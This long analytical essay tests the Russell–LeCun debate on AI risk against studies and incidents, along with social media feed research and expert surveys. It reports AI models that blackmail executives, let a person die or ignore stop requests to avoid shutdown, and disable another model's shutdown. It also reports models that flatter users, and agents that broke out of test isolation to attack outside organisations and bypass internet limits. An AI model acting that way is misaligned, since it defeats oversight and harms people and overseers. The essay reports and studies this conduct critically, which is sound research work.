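In its 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested 16 models as agents with access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. According to VentureBeat's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate against executives*, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

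In those runs the model also had a goal that conflicted with the company's plans. Anthropic then removed the conflict and told the model that its replacement had the same goals and would perform better. Most models still resorted to blackmail at least some of the time. This result is the hardest to explain as a model protecting itself in order to finish its task, because the replacement would have carried on the work.

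Some models gave reasons that would still support Russell's explanation. The news site The Decoder reports that these models distrusted the replacement or argued that their survival was in the company's interest. Others wrote that "self-preservation is critical". In a passage that a reader quoted under Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, Anthropic's researchers said they could not tell how much of the behaviour came from a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning or suspicion of the set-up, but they suspected a combination.

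Instructions helped less here than in the maths test. Telling the models not to endanger people or use private affairs as leverage reduced blackmail from 96% to 37%. But these instructions only prohibited certain harms, whereas Rajamanoharan and Nanda had told their models to accept shutdown.

In a deliberately extreme version of the test, a model could prevent its replacement by letting an executive die in an emergency, and most models did so at least sometimes. LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, reports that DeepSeek-R1 had the highest rate, at 94%, and that only Claude Sonnet 3.7 always accepted its replacement.

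These results don't refute Zador's 2019 claim that killing people would almost never be a robot's best plan. Anthropic designed the scenario so that blackmail was the model's only way to meet its goal, much as Russell's toy model gave his robot a single button. The study shows what models may do when harm is the only way to stay on, but it doesn't measure how often they would choose harm if a harmless option, such as a polite email, also seemed likely to work.

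### Apes, desserts and missing controls

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, criticised this whole line of research in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared the studies to 1970s attempts to teach apes language. One chimpanzee, Washoe, signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and many people took this as evidence of grammar. The psychologist Herb Terrace later reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted many of the signs.

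Summerfield and colleagues thought that AI researchers were repeating several of these mistakes: relying on striking anecdotes, often lacking a proper control condition, and describing models as if they had human intentions. They gave the example of a model that is instructed to recommend one dessert and is then shown that another is better. Nobody sees a threat to humanity if it wavers between the two. A model told both to finish a set of problems and to shut down faces a similar conflict, and its wavering sounds sinister only because the conflict involves shutdown.

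They also compared a model to an actor, who may play a gangster convincingly without being violent offstage.

The dessert example is a good reason not to infer a motive from the shutdown tests. It is less reassuring about safety, because a model that keeps running after someone tells it to stop is a problem whatever the reason. The complaint about controls applied more to some studies than others. Anthropic had tested replacement and goal conflict separately, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda's version with no conflict is the sort of control that Summerfield and colleagues wanted. The complaint about contrived scenarios is harder to answer.

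In Anthropic's own tests, Claude resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. Tests may therefore understate the danger. But Anthropic did not control which runs Claude treated as real, and whatever made the scenario convincing may also have made blackmail more likely.

### Interrupting ordinary work

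Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, used records of AI agents doing programming and other computer tasks rather than invented scenarios. They inserted a request to stop into each record and asked a model to continue from there. The records covered 50 tasks from each of two standard benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 sessions between developers and an AI assistant. With seven models, six kinds of request and ten points of interruption, this made 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to see whether a request was genuine.

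The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% in the developer sessions. The highest failure rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench. Grok 4.6, a successor to the model that resisted most in Palisade's test, never had a failure rate above 0.4%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Palisade's, because a model in these tests failed if it postponed, refused or carried on with its work, and it had no shutdown mechanism to interfere with.

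Biyani and colleagues had earlier run 300 tests per model on each benchmark without the signature check, and most models did much worse. On Terminal-Bench, the rate was 47.5% for Qwen, 29.1% for Kimi K3 and 23% for Anthropic's Fable 5. In about three-quarters of the failures, the model kept working without any mention of postponing or refusing.

The models may sometimes have ignored stop requests as a sensible guard against forgery rather than to protect themselves, since anyone can write "stop now" in a file that an agent will read. When Biyani and colleagues hid fake shutdown requests in the task data, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 out of 32, Fable 5 obeyed one, and Qwen obeyed none.

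Forgery can't explain every case, because 61% of the failures in the developer sessions came after the signature check had confirmed that the request was genuine. The reason the models gave most often in those sessions was that the task came first. Others said that they had nearly finished, and Kimi took a warning about its budget as a reason to hurry, writing, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Biyani and colleagues did not list survival as a separate reason, though they put 8% to 17% of the failures under "other".

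Compliance also depended on the kind of request. In the main tests, models were most likely to comply when they learned that the team had cancelled the task and would not use their changes. Russell's explanation predicts this, because a cancelled task gives a machine no reason to continue, whereas the cancellation should make no difference to a machine that valued its own survival. The evidence is only suggestive, because in the runs without the signature check, models failed least often when a human overseer requested an emergency halt.

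A 2026 study by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, which tested whether models would protect other models, fits Russell's explanation less well. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials if the two had a history of working well together. The prompts did not stress the importance of finishing a task. Protecting another model isn't self-preservation, and it does not obviously help a model with its own work. It resembles loyalty, which is common in human writing.

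### Built in, or copied?

A model might acquire a drive to protect itself without anyone intending it. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes an earlier study in which Perez and colleagues gave models questionnaires. The models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on people's ratings. That would be consistent with a drive created by accident, though questionnaire answers are weak evidence of what a model will do. The 2026 paper also warns that choosing to keep running in a test does not demonstrate a motive.

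Researchers can deliberately train a drive for self-preservation into a model. For *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), they trained models to treat their own continued operation as worth preserving and tested them in 36 scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar threats. Another model scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for self-preservation. The trained behaviour carried over to these new situations. One conversation scored 8 because the model argued clearly for its own survival, although it did not refuse or deceive anyone. Such a drive should also have appeared in the versions of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's test with clear instructions or a finished task, but none of their three models showed any sign of one.

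Migliarini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for a bias in judgement instead. *Existential Indifference* (2026) explains the method. A model decides whether a new system should replace an old one, sometimes playing the old system and sometimes the new one. It shows bias if it invents drawbacks of switching when it faces replacement but dismisses the same drawbacks when it would take over. This is a well-designed control because only the role changes. The test still can't distinguish a drive for self-preservation from imitation of people, who also find good reasons for keeping their own jobs.

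Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of imitation in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four versions of a fairly small language model from scratch, varying only what each version read about AI. They then asked the models thousands of questions, each with one acceptable answer and one that would help a machine with bad intentions, for instance by letting it avoid shutdown.

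| Training text | Bad answers, main questions | Bad answers, questions unrelated to the added text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The text about AI that a model is trained on clearly affects its answers. The good examples had by far the largest effect, and most of it remained after the later training that turns such a model into an assistant. The effect of bad examples is much less certain. Guessing would produce 50% bad answers, so 51% may not mean much, and the extra documents made no difference to the unrelated questions. After the later training, the model trained on them gave fewer bad answers than the one trained on ordinary web text. These results measure answers to multiple-choice questions, not actions.

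In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic investigated why Claude had resorted to blackmail. They concluded that its safety training, which consisted mostly of conversations, had not prepared it to act as an agent. Claude treated the emails in the test as the start of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do, which it had probably learned from science fiction. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had another name, which suggests that the role it plays affects its behavior.

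To remedy this, Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on other stories and documents, including descriptions of the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and fiction about AIs that behave well. A large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though they had not written the stories to be about blackmail. They also trained Claude on examples of an AI resisting temptation in scenarios very like the tests. Examples that mostly just showed the AI behaving well reduced the average rate of misconduct in three tests from 22% to 15%, while the best examples in which it explained its reasons reduced the rate to about 3%.

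This is the best evidence that imitation contributed to the blackmail, but it isn't proof. Good stories might suppress the behaviour even if it had another cause. Anthropic was also studying its own product.

In the maths tests, and in many of the refusals to stop ordinary work, the models seem to have been pursuing their task, as Russell argued. Imitation more plausibly explains the blackmail and the protection of other models. The tests show little sign of a general survival drive in models that weren't trained to have one, though they can't rule out a weak one. LeCun and Zador were right to doubt that intelligence brings such a drive, but wrong if they thought machines would protect themselves only when designed to. OpenAI presumably didn't mean to build a model that ignores shutdown, and Anthropic certainly didn't train Claude to blackmail anyone.

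### How often it would happen

The percentages in these studies don't estimate how often models misbehave in ordinary use. Anthropic's researchers chose situations likely to cause trouble and left out safeguards such as monitoring. In 2025 they said they had not seen this kind of behaviour in real deployments. Fortune also describes a Google DeepMind study in which scheming for self-preservation almost vanished once the prompts no longer emphasised the model's goal. The researchers added that businesses hardly ever write prompts with that emphasis.

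The developer sessions used by Biyani and colleagues come closest to ordinary work, and other AI systems were less likely to recognise them as tests. A failure rate of 1.4% is low for an assistant fixing a web page but would be high for an emergency stop. Qwen ignored 18% of plain requests to stop in these sessions. But 50 sessions, interrupted at points the researchers chose, cannot represent everything people do with AI.

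In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. Three members of the team independently rated whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered enough of the subject and was likely to hold outside the laboratory. They judged self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence supports it but has serious limitations. The rating is not an estimate of probability. None of the 19 studies scored highly on whether its results would hold in real use, and Uuk and colleagues doubt that studies of the most dangerous behaviour ever could, because a fully realistic test might cause the harm it was meant to measure.

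## Would competent builders add safeguards in time?

In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun expected mistakes with AI "as with any new technology", and mentioned early jetliners that lost their wings and early cars without seat belts. He thought that only a very foolish builder would leave out safeguards altogether, and that people would correct a bad objective once its effects appeared. Russell thought that competent builders would also leave out things that matter, because nobody foresees them all, and that a powerful machine might do its damage before anyone could correct it.

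The jetliner example helps both of them. De Havilland had excellent engineers, but they did not foresee the metal fatigue that caused two of its Comets, the first jet airliners, to break up in flight in 1954. Investigators found the cause, manufacturers changed their designs, and flying became very safe. But each crash killed only the people on board, and the planes had no means of resisting being grounded.

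Pinker had made a broader version of LeCun's argument, that the "culture of safety in advanced societies" would deal with any serious risk from AI. Russell replied in IEEE Spectrum that this culture had produced Chernobyl, Fukushima and global warming. He added that when a culture of safety works, it consists of people pointing out how things might fail, which was what he was doing. Fukushima is a fair example, but Chernobyl is a poor one because the secretive Soviet system had little culture of safety.

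Russell's main example from existing technology was social media. He wrote that its algorithms had learned to win clicks "by manipulating human preferences, with disastrous consequences for democratic systems". In *Human Compatible* he explained that a program can more easily find posts someone will click on if her tastes are predictable, so a program that maximises clicks might learn to make her tastes more predictable.

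This accusation combines three claims: that the platforms maximised a poor measure of what people wanted, that this spread divisive content, and that the algorithms changed people's preferences to make them predictable. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good. Hardly anyone has tested whether the algorithms made people predictable.

### Clicks as a measure of what people want

*Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* estimates that Twitter users write about 400 million posts a day and that each user reads only a few hundred, so the platform has to rank posts. The company wants to keep people entertained so that they see more advertisements, but that aim is too general for a program to use in choosing the next post. Engineers therefore have the program predict something they can count, such as likes, replies or time spent looking.

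Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether Twitter's program picked tweets that users wanted to see. Two of them had earlier written with Russell about obedient robots. In February 2023 the team showed 806 Twitter users the top ten tweets the program had picked for them, mixed with the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed, and asked which they wanted to see. People preferred the program's choices by 0.06 standard deviations, a very small difference. They liked its political choices less than the newest political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own tests had found that the program made people spend more time on the site, so it was doing well on the company's measure.

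In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found a larger mismatch on X, as Twitter has been called since 2023. They asked 715 American users about their personal values, such as tradition and caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. The accounts people followed broadly matched their values (average correlation 0.30). But the posts that the feed algorithm promoted from those accounts tended to express values people cared about less (correlation −0.15). The mismatch was much stronger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a repeat of the study it disappeared for Republicans.

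Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. X's program has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, and people often reply to posts that annoy them. The researchers have not tested this explanation directly.

Asking people what they want doesn't solve the problem either. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's Twitter feed by that person's stated preferences, the feed contained less anger and hostility, mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. This supports Russell's view that a good objective is hard to write down, even for people who are trying to.

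### Facebook replaces its objective

LeCun had cited Facebook as an example of builders correcting their mistakes. In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially among friends and family, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. This was probably one of the changes LeCun described in the thread.

Hagey and Horwitz (2021) described what happened next in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (*The Wall Street Journal*). The new objective gave a post one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction and as many as 30 for a substantial comment. Arguments produce a lot of comments, and Facebook's researchers warned that the change was rewarding outrage. European political parties told the company they had started posting more attacks because of it. Zuckerberg resisted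 some proposed fixes because he worried that people would interact less.

Facebook eventually corrected part of this. Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in the *Washington Post* article *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* that the company's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were unusually likely to contain misinformation. In September 2020 Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. People then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and used Facebook as much as before.

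LeCun was right that competent people notice bad objectives and replace them. But Facebook's replacement was also a poor measure of what people wanted, and the company took more than two and a half years to remove one of the new measure's worst features, even though removing it did the company little or no harm. Facebook's staff knew about the problem for at least part of that time. Russell expected builders to fail because they could not foresee the harm, but here the company's reluctance to give up its measure of success was the bigger obstacle.

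### Did the feeds divide people?

There is good evidence that ranking by engagement spreads divisive content on Twitter. In the study by Milli and colleagues, the tweets chosen by the ranking program expressed more anger than the newest tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24 standard deviations). People also said these tweets made them feel worse about the other side.

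The evidence for Facebook is more mixed. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some users a feed with the newest posts first. Those users saw fewer uncivil posts on Facebook, which suggests that the usual ranking had been promoting such posts. But they also saw more posts from untrustworthy sources, so the usual ranking had been showing fewer of those.

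Seeing hostile posts does not necessarily make people more hostile. Guess and colleagues and Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*) tested this during the 2020 American election, in a project with Facebook's owner, Meta. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, published in *Science* in 2025) and Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026, *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*) ran experiments on X without the company's help.

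| Experiment | Who took part | Change to the feed | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram users, for three months | Newest posts first | No significant change |
| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 Facebook users, for three months | Posts from politically like-minded sources made up 36% of the feed instead of 54% | No measurable change; effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more ruled out |
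| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 X users, for a week | Far fewer hostile or antidemocratic posts for some, more for others | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party with fewer such posts, 2.5 degrees colder with more, on a 100-degree scale |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 X users, for seven weeks | Ranking program switched on or off | Switched on: views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. Switched off: no significant change |

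The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* reports that another experiment in the Meta project reduced the number of reshared posts and also found no change in attitudes.

Piccardi and colleagues may have found an effect because they changed the hostile posts themselves. Their browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which scored political posts for eight signs of hostility or contempt for democracy. The extension then moved the worst posts down the feed or added more of them. Participants' feelings shifted by about two degrees out of a hundred, which is about as much as American partisan hostility usually rises in three years. For the group with fewer hostile posts, the margin of error ran from almost nothing to four degrees. That group also felt less angry while reading, but the effect on their emotions was gone when the researchers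 surveyed them afterwards.

Gauthier and colleagues suggest why switching a program off might show no effect. People who started using X's ranked feed began to follow conservative activists and kept following them after the program was switched off, so an experiment that only removes the program would miss its earlier effects. Their result depends on about 1,200 people who had chosen to avoid the ranked feed before the study and may not be typical. They also found no effect on hostility between the parties.

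None of these experiments can show what happens when everybody uses a ranked feed for years. If politicians write angrier posts because the program rewards them, as the European parties told Facebook, people in the control group see those posts too. But the measured effects are small and don't support Russell's claim of disastrous consequences for democracy. He may still be right, but he was too confident given this evidence.

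A better objective also need not make a platform much less engaging or enjoyable. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in how long people stayed on X or how often they shared posts. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month experiment with a program that gave less prominence to people who post constantly and to posts likely to be toxic. The program reduced people's exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable. This supports LeCun's view that engineers can fix such objectives, though companies must still be willing to make the changes.

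### Did the feeds make people predictable?

Suppose someone clicks on 30 of every 100 gardening posts and 20 of every 100 posts about political scandals, but after a month of scandals she would click on 50 of every 100. A program that maximises the next click shows her gardening. But at 100 posts a month, gardening produces 360 clicks in a year, while scandals produce 570 (20 in the first month and 50 in each of the other eleven). A program that maximises clicks over the year will therefore show her scandals and change her tastes.

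Russell's claim depends on whether real programs plan that far ahead. Twitter's program, as Milli and colleagues describe it, predicted how a user would react to each tweet, which is the short-sighted kind of calculation. LeCun had similarly argued in the thread that existing systems did not invent new strategies to achieve their objectives. A company might still produce the effect without any program planning it. If engineers try many versions and keep those that bring people back, they could end up choosing one that strengthens people's habits.

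To confirm Russell's claim, researchers would have to show that a feed changed what people like, that the change made them easier to predict, and that the program or its designers selected posts because they had this effect. Gauthier and colleagues come closest. They found that X's program changed which accounts people followed, but they did not measure whether anyone became easier to predict. The claim describes a real danger for systems that plan over long periods, but nobody has shown that it happened on social media.

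### When people train the objective

In 2019 LeCun wanted part of a machine's objective to be trainable. AI companies now do something similar when they train language models on people's ratings of answers. A second program learns to predict the ratings, and training adjusts the language model until that program predicts high ratings for its answers.

LeCun had wanted this for minor aspects of an objective, alongside terms that engineers had hardwired. Language models have no such hardwired terms. The approach also differs from Russell's, because the training maximises a score that comes from people as if it were exactly what people want, with no allowance for uncertainty.

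OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, is a well-documented example of what can go wrong. The update added a reward based on users' clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and the new version flattered users. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI wrote that the new version also confirmed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company thought the changes had weakened its main reward, which had kept flattery in check.

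The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said its behaviour seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company had no specific test for flattery, although flattery was against its own guidelines. It began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

OpenAI's correction was much faster than Facebook's, which is good evidence for LeCun's view that builders repair their mistakes. But a competent company had also repeated a familiar mistake, because a thumbs-up, like a click, is a poor measure of what is good for someone. The flattery was easy to notice because it was extreme, and OpenAI might have taken far longer to notice milder flattery.

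### The incidents of 2026

The failures of summer 2026 were more serious because the systems harmed organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an OpenAI test of their hacking ability. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main purpose was to understand how the test was scored.

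This case resembles Russell's problem more closely than social media does. The agents had a score to achieve, and in pursuing it they did something nobody had asked for or wanted. The case also had a real victim, unlike the laboratory shutdown tests.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that people had set up wrongly, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Those tests dated back to April.

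OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its report *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic also stopped its external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its report *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

OpenAI's repairs did not prevent another failure. On 20 September, an agent in one of its training runs got past a restriction on internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a wider pause covering its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). The Associated Press instead linked the wider pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed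 American government websites. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

Russell can point out that these were two of the most capable AI companies in the world. They knew about the danger, had safeguards, and were running some of these tests to measure that danger. The safeguards still failed, and OpenAI's failed again after the company had spent weeks improving them. The victim of the July attack disclosed it before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

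LeCun can point out that people found the problems, stopped the systems and changed their plans. OpenAI gave up a release that would presumably have earned it a lot of money. No system in these accounts prevented its makers from pausing it. The damage was also far smaller than the catastrophe Russell had warned about.

LeCun could add that these were language models, which he has long called uncontrollable, and that nobody has tested his own design, which has hardwired guardrails. That is a fair defence of the design, but not of his 2019 claim that only foolish builders would leave out adequate safeguards. The companies leading the industry had left gaps in their safeguards, so either they were foolish or competent builders can leave gaps too.

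The incidents provide little evidence about whether his guardian machine would work, since nobody had built one to oppose the agents. The roughly 500 agents that did not join the attack don't count as guardians, because a guardian would have to stop it.

### Repairing mistakes and preventing them

Whether builders can rely on correction depends on how much harm a system does before they fix it. Suppose that one release in ten has a bad objective, that a bad objective does 5 units of harm a month, and that people take four months to notice and correct it. The average harm is 0.1 × 5 × 4, or 2 units per release. Checks before release that caught 80% of bad objectives would prevent 1.6 units of that harm. If the burden of those checks were equivalent to 3 units of harm, it would be better to release the system and repair it later.

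If a more powerful system does 50 units of harm a month, the average harm rises to 20 units, and the same checks prevent 16 of them, far more than the checks cost. Prevention also becomes more valuable if people take longer to notice the fault. If the harm is permanent, or the system can stop people from correcting it, repair may be worth nothing.

These numbers are invented, but they show why LeCun could be right about most software while Bengio was right to worry about waiting for bad effects to appear. A flattering chatbot can reasonably be fixed after release, since OpenAI could withdraw it within days. Facebook's objective could also be fixed, but people lived with its effects for years. The case for prevention is much stronger for agents that can break into other companies' computers, because withdrawing the agents does not undo the break-in.

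OpenAI prevented harm by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra after finding the fault before public release. LeCun's plan for safe AI relies on such tests, using trial and error in sandboxed systems that cannot affect the outside world. But in July the agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so his plan also requires a sandbox the agents cannot escape.

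## How far off was it? Etzioni's survey, other polls and what followed

Whether builders can prevent failures or only repair them afterwards depends partly on how soon very capable machines arrive. In March 2016, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, whom it honours for important work in AI, usually over at least ten years. The survey quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and had one question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

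Eighty fellows, or 41%, replied, according to *Etzioni 2016 survey* by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that collects forecasts about AI.

| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* on 20 September 2016, under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". The survey seems to have been his only one of this kind. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) lists nine surveys of AI experts carried out between 2009 and 2019, and only one is his.

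The poll was good evidence about what senior researchers expected. The fellows knew the field well, and 41% is a high response rate for a survey of busy people. Three-quarters of those who replied thought superintelligence would arrive one day, but only six expected it within 25 years. However, the headline was about danger, which none of the survey's questions covered.

### From "not soon" to "no threat"

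Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Since 92.5% of the fellows had answered "more than 25 years" or "never", he concluded that few of them saw superintelligence as a threat. This doesn't follow, because a fellow who expected superintelligence in forty years could still have seen it as a threat.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Russell made this objection in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in MIT Technology Review. Russell had taken part in the poll and answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had in effect counted him among the experts who saw no threat. Dafoe and Russell wrote that by the same logic people should ignore climate change. They also pointed out that Bostrom had expressly denied that his case depended on the idea that "we are on the threshold of a big breakthrough".

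They added that Etzioni could just as easily have chosen the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". That would have been an exaggeration too. The fellows had to choose from four answers that did not include "I don't know", so someone who thought superintelligence only slightly more likely than not would probably have picked a date.

Dafoe and Russell cited an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom as evidence of what experts thought about the danger. They wrote that Bostrom had surveyed the hundred most-cited AI researchers, and that more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. They did not mention that only 29 of the hundred had replied. On average, those 29 put the chance of a bad outcome at 13% and the chance of an extremely bad one at 8%. The total of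 21% is consistent with Dafoe and Russell's claim but doesn't confirm it, because a few very high estimates could have raised the average. "On balance bad" also includes many outcomes that would not threaten humanity's existence.

Dafoe and Russell had a stronger case about timing. These 29 researchers gave a median date of 2050 for a 50% chance of human-level AI. That was also well over 25 years away, so Etzioni's results did not contradict Bostrom's. FHI, the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed, says that a longer analysis by Dafoe and Russell found the two surveys similar. Dafoe was a research associate there, so this was not a neutral judgement, but the published figures support it.

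Dafoe and Russell ended with a warning from physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, described extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction that makes it possible. The story shows that a leading expert can be badly wrong about what is impossible, but it is little evidence of how often that happens, since experts have also promised plenty of technologies that never arrived.

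*MIT Technology Review* printed a response from Etzioni dated 2 November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that Bostrom had accepted a private apology. He thought all three of them agreed that people should judge the risk of AI by data and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He wrote that "time will tell" on their remaining differences. He did not defend the inference from "more than 25 years" to "no threat".

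Etzioni's considered view was milder than his headline. In an interview with Inverse, he said it was reasonable to think about malevolent AI as a possibility in fifty or a hundred years, or later. Russell could have accepted that, since in 2019 he put superintelligence about eighty years away. They disagreed about whether such a distant danger deserved work now, and a poll about dates could not settle that question.

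### Asking about the risk itself

Also in 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues asked researchers about the danger directly. They wrote to people who had recently published at two leading machine learning conferences. They repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and December 2024, adding four more publication venues starting in 2023. The results of the latest round came out only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, describes that round in detail.

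| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Year with a 50% chance that machines can do every task better | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 10% |

The dates are for high-level machine intelligence, which Grace and colleagues define as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked each person for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a curve to each person's answers, and averaged the curves. The table shows the year when the average curve reaches 50%.

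In the last column, the figures up to 2023 come from a question about the long-run effects of such machines, whose worst option was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The 2024 figure comes from a more direct question about AI causing human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer to that question in 2023 was also 5%, so the median doubled in a little over a year.

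A small shift in answers from 5% to 10% was enough to double the median, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. In 2023, 47% of respondents to the direct question already gave a chance of about 10% or higher. In 2024, 51% gave at least 10% across three versions of the question.

The answers also vary widely. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that a quarter of the researchers in the 2024 survey put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. That is fair as a description of the probabilities, but most respondents did agree about research priorities. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% by 2023, and was 72% in the 2024 survey.

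Whether these surveys contradict Etzioni depends on what he meant by a threat. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from such machines were more likely than bad ones, so most did not expect disaster. But 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and few people would say a risk that large is no threat.

People who cite the surveys as a warning can overstate them too. Aaron Scher of MIRI said on TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that, if people keep building AI, the median researcher sees about a 10% chance that it "kills us all". The researchers had estimated the chance of either extinction or permanent disempowerment, so some may have been thinking of a future in which people survive but machines are in charge.

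### Russell's argument, put to the vote

Grace and colleagues also asked about Russell's argument by name. They gave respondents a summary of his 2014 comment on Edge.org, which said that an advanced AI system gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want", and asked whether it pointed to an important problem. In 2023, 41% called it a very important problem, 13% put it among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Researchers rated it more important, harder and more urgent than they had in 2016.

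This is striking support for Russell, but the respondents did not generally think working on his problem today was more valuable than working on other AI problems. Many evidently accepted Russell's reasoning and still had some sympathy with Ng, who had said the work could wait.

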